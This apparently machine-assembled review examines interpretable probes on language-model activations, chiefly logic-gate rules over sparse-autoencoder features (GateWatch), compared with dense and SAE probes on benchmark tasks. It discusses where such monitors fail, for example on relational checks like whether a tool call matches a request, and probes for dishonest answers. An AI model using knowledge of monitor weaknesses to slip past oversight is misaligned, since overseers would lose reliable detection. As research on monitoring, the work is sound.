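LicketySPLIT looks ahead by one split, which is enough to find the XOR pair that one-at-a-time rankings miss. Splitting on feature 1 alone does not help separate the classes, but a greedy split on feature 2 then separates them perfectly, so the algorithm scores feature 1 as a good first split. Its running time grows with the square of the number of features, so, like checking every pair, it needs a shortlist that includes both features.

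On tabular data, optimal trees are usually slightly more accurate than greedy ones. Babbar and colleagues cite an average gap of one to two percentage points from earlier work, and gaps of up to ten points on some datasets. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) tested the claim on 109 real datasets and found that it holds only when the trees have the same depth limit. Without a limit, greedy trees can catch up in accuracy as the training data grow, but they stay larger. A rule-based probe always has a limit, so it is in the setting that favours optimal trees. Optimal trees also overfitted less than greedy ones when the researchers tuned tree size on held-out data.

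None of this guarantees a gain on a particular probing task. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared seven interpretable classifiers, including greedy trees and GOSDT, on 79 tabular classification datasets and found no stable ranking among them. The methods that optimise for sparsity took much longer to train. All three comparisons use tabular data, and *GateWatch* does not include an optimal tree.

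### Rule lists, rule sets and point systems

Rule-list and rule-set learners build their rules one AND-group at a time. RIPPER, a classic algorithm from 1995, grows a group by adding conditions, trims the ones that don't help on held-out examples, sets aside the examples the group covers, and starts on the next group. Later methods change how they find or judge the groups. Classy, for example, favors the list that gives the shortest combined description of the list and the labels, so an extra rule must shorten the description of the labels by more than it lengthens the description of the list. RuleFit takes its candidate rules from a collection of decision trees.

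In *TT-SPARSE*, Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin (2026) object that these methods extend a rule only by adding ANDs. The methods can still express (A OR B) AND (C OR D), but they need four groups: (A AND C) OR (A AND D) OR (B AND C) OR (B AND D).

Researchers have also learned rule sets from activations, again mostly to copy networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* describes NeSyViT, which removes the final classification layer of an image transformer, converts neuron activations to yes/no values and passes them to a rule learner called FOLD-SE-M. *Bern2Edge* (2026) mentions ECLAIRE, which extracts rule sets from a network's internal layers and works on larger networks than earlier methods of that kind.

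People can also write the rule by hand instead of learning it from data. *GAVEL* (2026) proposes that people share and adjust rules over a model's activations, as security teams already share rules for detecting attacks. One of its arguments is that a conventional detector needs thousands of activations for each category of harm, and retraining after every policy change. But a hand-written rule depends entirely on whether the descriptions of its features are accurate.

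The quick way to build an integer scoring system is to fit a logistic regression and round its weights. Rounding can flip the decision for an example near the cut-off, so a more careful method searches directly for the small whole-number weights that minimise errors plus a penalty for each feature used. Spanioli and David tried the quick method on activations, but with up to 256 features, far too many to add up by hand.

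### Rules learned by gradient descent

Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, improves a model by making many small changes to its weights. A rule can't be changed in small steps, since a feature is either in the rule or not. Differentiable rule models therefore use a soft version of the rule during training and a hard one afterwards.

TT-Sparse, the model in Soegeng and colleagues' paper, does this for the choice of features. Each of its nodes has a score *s*ᵢ for every feature and uses only the *k* features with the highest scores. To work out how the scores should change, training replaces this hard choice with a soft one, in which feature *i* counts with weight

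πᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*ᵢ/τ + *c*))

The constant *c* makes the weights add up to *k*, and τ controls how soft the choice is. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 and *k* = 1, the weights are about 0.55, 0.31 and 0.14 at τ = 1, and about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.00 at τ = 0.25. A feature just outside the top *k* still gets some weight, so training can raise its score enough to select it.

A node outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its *k* chosen features is positive. After training, a program lists the node's output for all 2*ᵏ* input patterns and converts the list into an exact formula. A single node cannot represent XOR, although Soegeng and colleagues describe the nodes as able to represent any Boolean function of their inputs. The full model can represent XOR because its final layer takes a weighted sum of the node outputs and the original features. For example, if one node computes *a* AND *b*, the sum *a* +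 *b* − 2(*a* AND *b*) is 1 when exactly one of *a* and *b* is on and 0 otherwise. The finished model resembles a scoring system built from features and short rules more than it resembles a single rule.

Soegeng and colleagues report that, on 28 tabular datasets, their model predicted better than existing rule learners and used simpler rules. On a heart-disease dataset, it reached an AUROC of 0.91 with a rule complexity of 15, well below the 50 at which they say people can no longer follow a rule set. They disclose in the paper that they work for a company that sells products based on the model. They did not test it on activations.

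### Compile: from weights to a circuit

*GateWatch* describes three ways to build a rule from the top *K* yes/no features. Each has a gate budget, the largest number of two-input gates the rule may contain. NOT operations don't count toward the budget.

The first, called Compile, starts from a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. It multiplies all the weights by the same number, rounds them to integers and passes the resulting weighted sum to chip-design software, which is good at simplifying arithmetic with known constants. For example, a circuit that multiplies any two numbers needs many gates, but multiplying by five takes only a shift and an addition. A finished probe's weights are also constants, so the software can build them into a network of gates that makes exactly the same decisions as the probe.

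Here is an invented spam probe with three features:

- *b*₁: the "promotional offer" feature fired anywhere
- *b*₂: an "urgent wording" feature fired anywhere
- *b*₃: the "personal name" feature fired at the last token

Suppose the regression gives a bias of −1.4 and weights of 2.1, 1.8 and −2.4. With a scale of 10, the probe flags a message when

−14 + 21*b*₁ + 18*b*₂ − 24*b*₃ ≥ 0

Three yes/no features allow eight patterns:

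| *b*₁ | *b*₂ | *b*₃ | Sum | Decision | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −14 | pass | pass |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −38 | pass | pass |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | flag | flag |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −20 | pass | pass |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 | flag | flag |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −17 | pass | pass |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 25 | flag | flag |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | flag | pass |

The probe flags a message exactly when at least two of these three conditions hold: it contains an offer (*b*₁), it contains urgent wording (*b*₂), it does not end with a name (NOT *b*₃). All three conditions count equally in the decisions, although the name is weighted most heavily and the urgent wording least.

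The majority rule takes four gates:

(*b*₁ AND *b*₂) OR ((*b*₁ OR *b*₂) AND NOT *b*₃)

If the budget is two gates, Compile has to prune. For every gate, it tries replacing the output with 0, with 1 or with either of the gate's inputs, and measures accuracy on the validation examples. The importance of gate *g* is the smallest loss among the four:

I(*g*) = current accuracy − best accuracy after replacing *g*

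Replacing the gate "*b*₁ AND *b*₂" with 0 leaves the final OR with nothing to add, so the design software removes that gate as well. What remains is

(*b*₁ OR *b*₂) AND NOT *b*₃

which has two gates and differs from the original only on the pattern 111. Replacing the same gate with *b*₁ would also leave two gates, but would change the pattern 101 instead.

Compile compares the two replacements on the validation data. Suppose the 100 validation messages include three with pattern 111, two of them spam, and twelve with pattern 101, three of them spam. Passing the messages with pattern 111 would turn two correct answers into errors and correct one error, a net loss of one point. Flagging those with pattern 101 would lose six points, so Compile ranks the first replacement higher.

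In larger circuits, Compile replaces a batch of the least important gates, simplifies the circuit again and rescores what is left. It repeats this until the circuit fits the budget or stops shrinking. One replacement can remove many gates. In Spanioli and David's example, a circuit goes from seven gates to one.

The validation set of 100 examples is small for this procedure. A circuit with 6,000 gates has about 24,000 possible replacements, but accuracy on 100 examples can change only in steps of one percentage point. Many replacements will therefore look equally harmless, including some that do harm.

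### Search and Train

The second method, Search, looks for formulas directly with PySR, a symbolic-regression program. PySR keeps populations of candidate formulas, scores them on the fit examples and makes new ones by altering or combining the better ones. For example, it could change "offer OR name" to "offer AND NOT name", the two-feature spam rule. Spanioli and David allow only AND, OR, XOR and NOT, and run 24 populations for 600 rounds. From the formulas of several sizes that PySR returns, they use the validation examples to choose one within the gate budget.

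Unlike Compile, Search does not have to start from a weighted sum, but the number of possibilities grows quickly with *K*. There are 35,960 ways to choose four features out of 32, and four yes/no features allow 65,536 different rules, which makes about 2.4 billion combinations before the gate budget excludes some of them. The program only samples this space, so it may not find the best rule.

The third method, Train, fits a network of soft gates by gradient descent. Each layer has half as many nodes as the one before, down to a single output. Every node takes two inputs and has 16 weights, one for each possible yes/no function of those inputs. These functions include AND, OR, XOR, "always 0" and "copy the first input". During training, the node outputs a weighted mix of all 16 functions. With *a* and *b* between 0 and 1, the soft version of AND is *ab*, OR is *a* + *b* − *ab*, and XOR is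 *a* + *b* − 2*ab*.

After training, each node keeps only the function with the largest weight, which can change the network's output. For example, a node that is 60% AND and 40% OR outputs 0.4 when *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, but 0 once it becomes a pure AND. A later node may have relied on that 0.4. To reduce these changes, Spanioli and David add one penalty that pushes each node towards a single function and another for differences between the predictions of the soft network (with mixed functions) and the hard network (with one function per node). They also initialize every node to copy one of its inputs.

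Train can handle more input features than Search, but the wiring between nodes is fixed in advance, so training changes only what each node computes. The finished rules average only 2.2 gates and 3.1 features. In a task that routes support tickets to IT or HR, one run produced a single OR gate over two features that was 72.7% accurate.

### Which method works best

With access to all layers and tokens and at most five gates, Search averages 80.49% over the 24 tasks, Compile 78.48% and Train 78.42%. The gap between Compile and Train is too small to be meaningful. When Spanioli and David choose *K* by test accuracy instead of validation accuracy, Train rises to 79.32% but Compile stays at exactly 78.48%. Every other rule-building configuration gains about a point or more from this cheating, so the unchanged Compile figure is worth checking.

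Search is the most accurate on 12 tasks, Compile on 8 and Train on 4, counting ties for Compile. Spanioli and David conclude that the methods complement each other and recommend building all three and keeping the one with the best validation accuracy. The margins on each task support this less than the counts do. Where Compile or Train wins, it beats Search by less than two points, while Search wins by up to six. Even a perfect choice for every task would raise the average only from 80.5% to 80.9%, and a choice based on 100 validation examples will sometimes be wrong.

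Another option is to run all three rules and take a majority vote. Spanioli and David tried this on ten tasks in an earlier version of their system. Their rules had up to ten gates and used only the last token. The vote averaged 78.95%, against 78.32% for Search alone, and beat the best single rule on six tasks. These figures are optimistic because they chose *K* using the test data. The gain is also small, given that a person must now read three rules instead of one.

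At least one of the three rules gave the right answer on 91.76% of examples. Spanioli and David take this as a sign that a better way of combining the rules could help, but much of the apparent potential would arise from three different guesses at any yes/no question. At least one of three coin flips would be right 87.5% of the time. On a commonsense task where the individual rules score between 55% and 64%, at least one is right on 91.92% of examples, slightly less than the 93% expected if their errors were independent.

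### What the gate budget costs

Halving the budget from ten gates to five makes little difference to rules with access to all layers and tokens. The effect is larger when the features are worse, as the mean accuracies show:

| Method | Layer 20, last token | All layers, last token | All layers, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compile, unpruned | 79.17% | not tested | not tested |
| Search, up to 10 gates | 75.33% | 79.26% | 80.77% |
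| Search, up to 5 gates | 74.02% | 78.54% | 80.49% |
| Compile, up to 10 gates | 71.37% | 75.30% | 78.17% |
| Compile, up to 5 gates | 70.95% | 75.01% | 78.48% |
| Train | 72.51% | 77.20% | 78.42% |

Search scores 1.3 points lower with the smaller budget at layer 20, 0.7 lower with all layers, and 0.3 lower with all layers and tokens. The gap may shrink because extra gates add less when a few features are strong. With full access, rules built under the ten-gate budget also have only about 5.5 gates on average.

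Compile does slightly better with the smaller budget. On one task, recognising duplicate questions, its five-gate rule scores 78.9% and its ten-gate rule 68.6%. Pruning stops as soon as a circuit fits the budget, so a ten-gate run usually ends before it reaches the smaller rules, even when they are better.

The unpruned circuits, which have almost no size limit, contain 6,157 gates on average, ranging from 9 to 12,383 depending on the task. Their accuracy, 79.17%, is the same as that of the rounded weights because the design software preserves every decision. Pruning them to at most five gates lowers accuracy by 8.2 points. The nine-gate circuit, which detects fake news, stays at 98.9%, but on a task about whether an excuse for neglecting a duty is valid, accuracy falls from 78.2% with 10,902 gates to 59.1%.

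Spanioli and David compare the unpruned circuits with their five-gate Search rules, which score 80.49% with about a thousandth of the gates. But the Search rules can use every layer and token, while the unpruned circuits use only layer 20 at the last token. When limited to that layer and token, five-gate Search rules score 74.02%, about five points less than the unpruned circuits. The extra gates did improve the score, but access to better features more than made up for losing them.

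### Whether the logic or the features matter more

To separate the two, Spanioli and David trained four other classifiers on the features in each five-gate Search rule: logistic regression, a decision tree, a small neural network (an MLP) and XGBoost, which adds up many small trees. These averaged between 80.39% and 80.61%, compared with 80.49% for the rules. With the features from Compile and Train, the other classifiers scored 0.5 to 1.2 points higher than the rules, so those two methods use their features slightly less well.

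A near-tie was likely from the start. An average Search rule uses 3.8 features, which allow about 14 patterns. Most tasks have 924 fit examples, or more than 60 per pattern, which is enough for any reasonable learner to get close to the best score that collisions allow.

The result for logistic regression is more informative because logistic regression can't represent XOR. If the Search rules often depended on such interactions, it would perform worse than they do, but on average it doesn't. So the ability to express XOR, which is one argument for using logic gates, helped very little on these tasks. It might help more with a different shortlist, since ranking features one at a time tends to remove pairs that are useful only when combined with XOR.

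In these experiments, the choice of features matters much more than the form of the rule. Access to all layers and tokens adds 6.5 points to five-gate Search rules.

All four classifiers received features that Search had already chosen, and Search's strength may be in choosing features. Spanioli and David acknowledge that they did not test sparse classifiers that select their own features from all layers and tokens under the same budget, such as a logistic regression limited to four features or a SPLIT tree with five leaves. If either reached about 80.5%, the reasons to prefer logic circuits would be readability and efficiency rather than accuracy. Weighted sums could be competitive, since the sparse neuron detectors that Ke and colleagues built for tool-use failures matched or beat dense ones while using 23 to 627 times fewer features. However, those detectors selected from neurons rather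 than SAE features, and for different tasks.

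## Measuring accuracy against other probes

With at most five gates, Spanioli and David's rules average 80.49% accuracy on 24 tasks. To judge that score, we need to compare it with those of other probes evaluated on the same tasks in the same way.

### What a fair comparison needs

All the probes should read the same layers and tokens. If a rule that reads a whole text beats a logistic probe that reads only the last token, the extra tokens may be the entire reason.

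The baselines also have to be strong. On the 24 tasks, logistic regression on raw activations averages 83.76% accuracy, while a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar training examples, averages 75.76%. The rules beat nearest neighbours by almost five points but trail logistic regression by more than three, so comparing them only with nearest neighbours would be misleading.

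Every choice, such as how many features to keep, should use validation data, and only the final score should use test data. The best of several noisy scores is usually too high. For example, if eight rules each have a true accuracy of 80% and make independent errors, the highest score on 100 examples will typically be about 86%.

Accuracy can also mislead when attacks are rare. Suppose a probe catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages. Its accuracy on a balanced test set is 92.5%. But if only one message in 1,000 is an attack, 100,000 messages contain 100 attacks. The probe catches 90 of them and raises 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its flags are correct. A probe that never flags anything would be 99.9% accurate on the same traffic.

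AUROC avoids this dependence on the base rate, but it suits rules badly, because it depends on how a probe ranks texts and a rule outputs only 0 or 1. Counting ties as half, a rule's AUROC is

(share of positives flagged + share of negatives passed) / 2

which is 0.925 in the example. A dense probe that makes exactly the same decisions can have a higher AUROC, because its scores also rank the texts on each side of the cut-off. This extra information has a practical use. Anyone who wants fewer false alarms can raise a dense probe's cut-off, whereas a rule has no cut-off to raise, so they would have to fit a different rule.

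Finally, scores need error bars. An accuracy *p* measured on *n* test examples has a standard error of about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 80%, the standard error is about 0.6 percentage points with 3,975 examples and 4 points with 99.

### The benchmark of 113 datasets

The main benchmark in this area comes from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025). It has 113 datasets, each with a yes/no question about a text, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. Spanioli and David took their tasks and baselines from this benchmark.

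The researchers ran the texts through Gemma-2-9B and trained probes on the last token's activations at layer 20. They chose that layer because the baselines did best there. The five baselines, each with ten settings to choose from, were logistic regression, logistic regression on activations compressed to fewer dimensions, nearest neighbours, XGBoost and a small neural network. For the SAE probes, the researchers ranked features by their difference in means, kept the top 16 or 128, and fitted an L1-penalised logistic regression to those, so each probe is a weighted sum of features rather than a rule.

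The comparison tests whether SAE probes would help someone who already has the five baselines. For each dataset, the researchers picked the baseline with the highest validation AUROC and recorded its test AUROC. They then added the SAE probes to the pool and picked again. The change in test AUROC measures how much the SAE probes contributed. The paper calls this method the "quiver of arrows".

It can't work when the validation data misrepresent the test data. In those cases the researchers compared logistic regression directly with one SAE probe.

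| Condition | What changed | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing; up to 1,024 training examples, balanced classes | Pool with and without SAE probes | SAE probes picked for 14 of 113 datasets; average AUROC fell slightly |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Pool with and without SAE probes | No meaningful gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positives, in training and test data alike | Pool with and without SAE probes | No meaningful gain at any ratio |
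| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | Logistic regression against one SAE probe | Logistic regression better on average |
| Covariate shift | Altered test texts for 8 datasets, for example in another language | Logistic regression against one SAE probe | Logistic regression better on average |

The researchers expected the four difficult conditions to favour SAE probes. If a model has a feature for the concept being probed, a probe that starts from features should need fewer examples to find it and be less able to fit wrong labels. SAE probes won on some datasets. With scarce or imbalanced data, validation selected them for up to 40 datasets at a time, but the average test score didn't improve.

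The method may put SAE probes at a disadvantage, because adding several of them to the pool makes it more likely that the probe selected did well on the validation data by luck and will do worse on the test data. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this, but they compared SAE probes directly with logistic regression and found the same ordering in every condition. They found similar results on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, though they did not repeat the covariate shift condition. They disclose that they looked at test scores when choosing which SAEs to use, which, if anything, should help the SAE probes.

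Two other results from Kantamneni and colleagues are relevant to short rules. AUROC rose with the number of features on almost every dataset, which suggests that a probe limited to four features would score lower than one that keeps more. The SAE probes also got worse when feature values were converted to yes/no values with a cut-off of 1, the same cut-off Gallifant and colleagues used. Gallifant and colleagues had often found no loss, but they applied the cut-off after adding up a feature's values over the tokens, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues took the largest value.

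### When SAE probes do better

That benchmark uses only the last token, so it may hide an advantage of SAE features, which are easy to combine across tokens. The usual method is max-pooling, which takes each feature's largest value at any token in the text. The ANY token rule is the yes/no version of max-pooling, because a feature's largest value passes the threshold exactly when the feature fires on at least one token. Evidence on max-pooled SAE probes therefore applies more directly to *GateWatch* than evidence on last-token probes.

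*Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, OpenAI, 2025) compared such probes on activations from a version of GPT-4o. The tasks were to detect harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions, and positive film reviews. Max-pooled SAE probes generally beat logistic regression on the last token's raw activations. Max-pooling the raw activations, rather than using the last token's, made the raw probe worse. This fits the earlier point that residual-stream coordinates have no meaning of their own, so a coordinate's largest value across a text is not evidence of anything in particular.

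The exception was film reviews, where max-pooled SAE probes did worse than probes on the last token when there were few training examples. Tillman and Mossing suggest that by the last token the model has already summarised the review's sentiment, so the other tokens mostly add noise. SAE probes that read only the last token did better than the max-pooled ones, which supports this explanation.

They found that about 1,000 features worked best overall, but ten were competitive for harassment when there was plenty of training data. That is encouraging for short rules, although the harassment test set has only 149 positive and 373 negative passages. At that size, an AUROC of 0.90 has a standard error of a little under 0.02, so the test can't distinguish probes with similar scores.

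What the study lacks is a raw-activation probe designed to read many tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues trained one, called an attention probe. It learns two vectors, *q* and *v*, and computes

score = Σₜ *a*ₜ (*v* · *h*ₜ), with *a*ₜ = e^(*q* · *h*ₜ) / Σₛ e^(*q* · *h*ₛ)

where *h*ₜ is the activation vector at token *t*. The vector *v* measures how strongly each token points to the label, and *q* decides how much each token counts. A token that matches *q* well can dominate the score even in a long text, where a plain average would dilute it.

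The comparison with the attention probe showed that most of the SAE probes' apparent advantage came from reading more tokens. In a subset of the benchmark, last-token SAE probes beat the last-token baseline on 2.2% of datasets, and max-pooled SAE probes beat it on 19.6%. When last-token and whole-text versions were available for both the SAE probes and the baselines, the SAE probes won on only 8.7%. The paper gives the subset as 60 datasets, but these percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, perhaps because some comparisons were ties. If so, the fall from 19.6% to 8.7% comes from just five datasets, and its exact size is not very informative.

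Max-pooling improved SAE probes in both papers. Max-pooled SAE probes generally beat last-token raw probes on Tillman and Mossing's tasks, but did so on only about a fifth of the datasets Kantamneni and colleagues tried. It is unclear how much of the lead on Tillman and Mossing's tasks would remain against an attention probe.

Tillman and Mossing favoured a different method, prompted probing, which appends a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" to the passage and then probes the last token. Prompted probes needed the fewest training examples, and with plenty of examples they were about as good as SAE probes. However, the model has to process each passage again with the question, which ordinary probes and rules don't require.

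### When positive examples are rare

*GateWatch* uses 462 fit examples per class for most tasks. Someone who wants to detect a rare failure may have five positives and thousands of negatives. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) compared using all the negatives with discarding most of them to balance the classes.

They trained several kinds of probe to detect spam emails with Gemma-2-9B and dishonest answers with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The unbalanced training sets had 1,750 negatives for spam and 340 for dishonesty. Recall here is the share of positives a probe catches when it wrongly flags 1% of negatives. The figures are average gains from using the extra negatives, for the five probes with the highest AUROC:

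| Task | Positives | Gain in AUROC | Gain in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1–10 | 0.045 | 0.093 |
| Spam | 50–150 | 0.000 | 0.015 |
| Dishonesty | 1–10 | 0.055 | 0.034 |
| Dishonesty | 50–150 | 0.007 | 0.041 |

So extra negatives help most when positives are very scarce. The gain didn't clearly carry over when the spam probes classified text messages instead of emails. On text messages, unbalanced training with 1–10 positives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall by 0.031.

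Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write more spam from the few real examples. Adding a moderate number of these synthetic messages helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Adding ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse on average, probably because the probes learned the style of the generated messages.

The results don't fully support the word "reliable" in the title. Spam is an easy concept for a modern model, and the researchers removed every email that the model misjudged when asked about it. Their test sets were also balanced, so the scores don't reflect the many false alarms that occur when the target is rare.

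They did not test rules, and their SAE probes used 1,024 features. But the case for extra negatives should be at least as strong for rules, because a rule-builder must choose a few features from a huge pool. With five positives and five negatives, a feature that fires at random in half of all texts has a 1 in 1,024 chance of separating the classes perfectly. Among 100,000 such features, about 100 would do so by chance. With 1,750 negatives, each of those 100 features would fire in roughly 875, so none could have a firing asymmetry much above 0.5. Extra negatives can't make up for a shortage of positives, though. *GateWatch* also needs positives for its validation set, and five leave none to spare.

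### GateWatch's 24 tasks

Spanioli and David chose 24 of the 113 datasets so that each tests a different kind of concept. The main results are:

| Probe | What it reads | Inputs used | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best activation probe | Layer 20, last token | Raw activations | 83.84% |
| SAE probe | Layer 20, last token | 265 SAE features on average | 81.66% |
| Search rule, up to five gates | All layers and tokens | 3.8 SAE features on average | 80.49% |
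| Search rule, up to five gates | Layer 20, last token | At most 6 SAE features | 74.02% |

For each task, the best activation probe is whichever of the five baselines scored highest on validation data. Choosing among them barely helps, since plain logistic regression is only 0.08 points behind.

With full access, the rules trail the SAE probe by 1.17 points. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −3.6 to +1.3 points, so the data are compatible with no difference but also with a deficit of more than three points. The interval is wide because the gap varies so much from task to task.

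The rules score 3.35 points below the best activation probe, but Spanioli and David don't give an interval for this difference. The same kind of calculation on their per-task scores gives an interval of roughly −5.6 to −1.1 points. This excludes zero, so the rules do seem somewhat less accurate than an ordinary dense probe, even though the dense probe reads far less of the model.

The rules beat the SAE probe on 10 tasks and lose to it on 14. Spanioli and David also report that five-gate rules are the most accurate probes on 8 tasks. That count seems to combine more than one construction method, because Search beats the best activation probe on 7 tasks and the eighth appears to be fake news, where the Compile rule scores 100%. Validation data are meant to prevent picking the best method for each task after seeing the test results.

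The headline score of 80.49% has a milder version of this problem, because it is for Search alone, the method with the highest average test score. Spanioli and David don't report the accuracy of the procedure they recommend, which keeps whichever of the three rules does best on validation data. But Search's lead is large enough that it would probably have scored highest on other data too.

### Equal access

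When the rules are given only the baselines' inputs, they average 74.02%, which is 7.64 points below the SAE probe. They beat the SAE probe on only one task, fake news. Spanioli and David disclose this result prominently and describe their main comparison as one between deployable systems, not between classifiers with the same inputs.

That is a reasonable thing to compare, but it changes what the result means. The three tasks that they highlight as successes for the rules all depend on the extra access:

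| Task | SAE probe | Rule with equal access | Rule with full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing tickets to IT or HR | 62.03% | 60.05% | 76.67% |
| Sadness in tweets | 58.10% | 57.36% | 68.14% |
| Five-star Amazon reviews | 89.44% | 82.87% | 95.49% |

With equal access, the rules lose all three.

Nobody has measured the accuracy of dense and SAE probes that read all 42 layers and every token on these tasks. Spanioli and David ran such probes, but only to measure speed, and with random weights. The earlier experiments with whole-text probes suggest that some baselines would improve, in which case the 1.17-point gap underestimates how much accuracy is lost by using a short rule. An attention probe at layer 20 would be an easy first test.

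Even with equal access, the comparison is not fully equal, because the SAE probe uses 265 features and a five-gate rule can use at most six. The sparse classifiers that Spanioli and David didn't test would be a closer comparison.

### Small and lopsided test sets

A rule with a true accuracy of 80% has a standard error of four points on the 100 validation examples, so the builder often keeps a rule that isn't the best available. This doesn't bias the final scores, because the test examples are separate. Better selection would help the SAE probe almost as much as the rules. Choosing by test scores raises the SAE probe's accuracy by 0.94 points and Search's by 1.21.

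Most of the test sets are large, but three have only 99 examples, so a difference of a few answers on one of them doesn't mean much by itself. On one of the three, which covers toxic messages, the rule beats the SAE probe by 4.04 points, with 88 correct answers against 84. On another, which asks whether a medical text concerns a digestive disease, the rule classifies two fewer texts correctly than the SAE probe.

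The third is TruthQA, where the probe has to recognise incorrect answers to questions. Out of 99 examples, the rule gets 72 right and the SAE probe 86, which is the rules' largest deficit on any task. A difference of 14 is hard to attribute to chance even in a test this small, but the true difference could easily be half as large or considerably larger. The average over all 24 tasks gives these 99 texts the same weight as a test set of 3,975. Excluding the three small tests reduces the rules' average deficit against the SAE probe from 1.17 points to about 0.8, mostly because of TruthQA.

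The test set for AI-generated text has 3,975 examples, but 98.8% of them belong to one class, so a probe could score about 98.8% by giving every text the same answer. The rule scores 98.84%, and Search and Compile both get exactly that score with either gate budget, so they may be giving every test text the same answer. The training data are balanced, so a rule that did this in training would have scored only about 50%. But a rule could separate the training texts by some detail that is missing from the test set, and then give the same answer for every test text.

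The SAE probe scores 97.81% on this task, so the task counts as one of the rules' ten wins. Unlike accuracy, balanced accuracy could show whether either probe recognises AI-generated text. It gives both classes equal weight, so a probe that always gave the same answer would score 50%.

### Content tasks and relational tasks

The averages combine two kinds of task on which accuracy differs widely. In 13 content tasks, such as spam and sentiment, the label depends mostly on which concepts appear in the text. In 11 relational tasks, such as deciding whether two questions have the same meaning, the label depends on how parts of the text relate to each other or to facts about the world.

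| | Content tasks (13) | Relational tasks (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Rules against the SAE probe | +2.57 points | −5.58 points |
| Rules against the best activation probe | +0.35 points | −7.73 points |

The evidence that the rules trail the SAE probe on relational tasks is much stronger than the evidence that they lead on content tasks. Rough 95% intervals for the difference (rules minus SAE probe) are −7.9 to −3.3 points on relational tasks and −0.3 to +5.4 on content tasks. The rules score lower on 10 of the 11 relational tasks. Their lead on content tasks comes largely from ticket routing and sad tweets, and shrinks to about 0.8 points without those two.

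The division is imperfect. The averages match when grammaticality counts as a content task, but whether a sentence is grammatical depends on more than the concepts in it. Moving that task to the other group barely changes the pattern. The pattern means that the 80.49% depends heavily on the mix of tasks. If Spanioli and David had chosen mainly content tasks, the rules would have matched or beaten the SAE probe.

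The worst results are on TruthQA (−14.1 points against the SAE probe), deontology (−8.5) and temporal sense (−8.3). The deontology task is to judge whether an excuse for neglecting a duty is valid, and the temporal sense task is to judge whether a statement about time is plausible.

An invented example shows why a few presence tests do poorly on questions like these. Suppose a text mentions either a haircut or a holiday, and a duration of either thirty minutes or two weeks. Only a thirty-minute haircut and a two-week holiday are plausible. If all four combinations are equally common, each feature fires equally often in plausible and implausible texts. This is the XOR pattern again, so ranking features one at a time would discard all of them.

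Even if the ranking kept these features, one XOR gate could handle haircuts and holidays, but texts about marathons or degree courses would each need their own features and gates. A rule with at most six features could cover very few topics. The same problem arises in detecting duplicate questions. "How do I boil an egg?" and "How long should I boil an egg?" activate much the same features as a pair of real duplicates, and a feature for eggs is useless for questions about cars.

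A short rule could still succeed if the model had a single feature for the relation itself, such as "the answer doesn't fit the question", that fired at the last token. On the three worst tasks, the signal seems to exist but to be spread over many features. On temporal sense, a weighted sum of up to 256 yes/no features from layer 20 at the last token scores 86.24%, above the SAE probe's 84.07%. The five-gate rule scores 75.73%, even though it can choose from every layer and token. The same weighted sum also beats the five-gate rule on TruthQA (80.81% against 72.73%) and deontology (78.19% against 72.18%). Because the weighted sum also uses yes/no features, reducing features to yes or no can't be the main problem on these tasks, and the rule probably does worse because it uses so few features.

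Presence tests help somewhat on relational tasks. Adding ANY and COUNT2 to rules that already read all the layers raised accuracy by an average of 1.6 points on these tasks, compared with 2.3 on content tasks. On duplicate questions, accuracy rose from 71.0% to 77.6%, possibly because some pairs can be classified by their topic or wording without really comparing the two questions.

The distinction matters for monitoring because many of the properties people want to monitor are relational. Unlike detecting an insult, which is a question of content, judging whether a tool call does what the user asked requires comparing the call with the request. Ke and colleagues' tool-use results fit this pattern at least loosely. Detecting invalid arguments, which means checking the values in a call against the request, took far more neurons than detecting that a model was about to skip a call it needed.

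## Reading the rule and checking what it means

A short rule lets anyone who knows which features fired work out the decision by hand, but it doesn't guarantee that they will understand what each feature stands for or why the rule works. Whether the "promotional offer" feature detects promotional offers depends on the SAE, and whether such offers distinguish spam from other messages depends on the data.

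### What GateWatch's rules contain

The table lists features from five rules that Spanioli and David built, with the descriptions shortened.

| Task | Test accuracy | The rule's features include |
|---|---|---|
| Is a headline clickbait or factual? | 96.69% | strong emotion; punctuation and special characters; criticism of social concepts; gossip |
| Is a message spam? | 96.80% | offers of insurance or services; online lending; parts of legal and formal documents; punctuation and capitalisation; media handling |
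| Should a ticket go to IT or HR? | 72.70% | employment discrimination |
| Is a sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 80.00% | financial growth and scientific findings; legal terms and evidence |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | not given | scientific processes; intellectual property; activism; crises and emergencies; punctuation |

Clickbait often relies on emotion and gossip, so the descriptions in the clickbait rule fit the task, and a reader can see why the rule might work. But the reader also has to know which class is positive. Spanioli and David code factual headlines as positive, so anyone who assumes that an output of 1 means clickbait will read the rule backwards.

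The spam rule is harder to interpret. Offers and loans look like signs of spam, but the rule flags a message only if the media-handling feature also fires at the last token. The description doesn't explain why spam should have to meet that condition.

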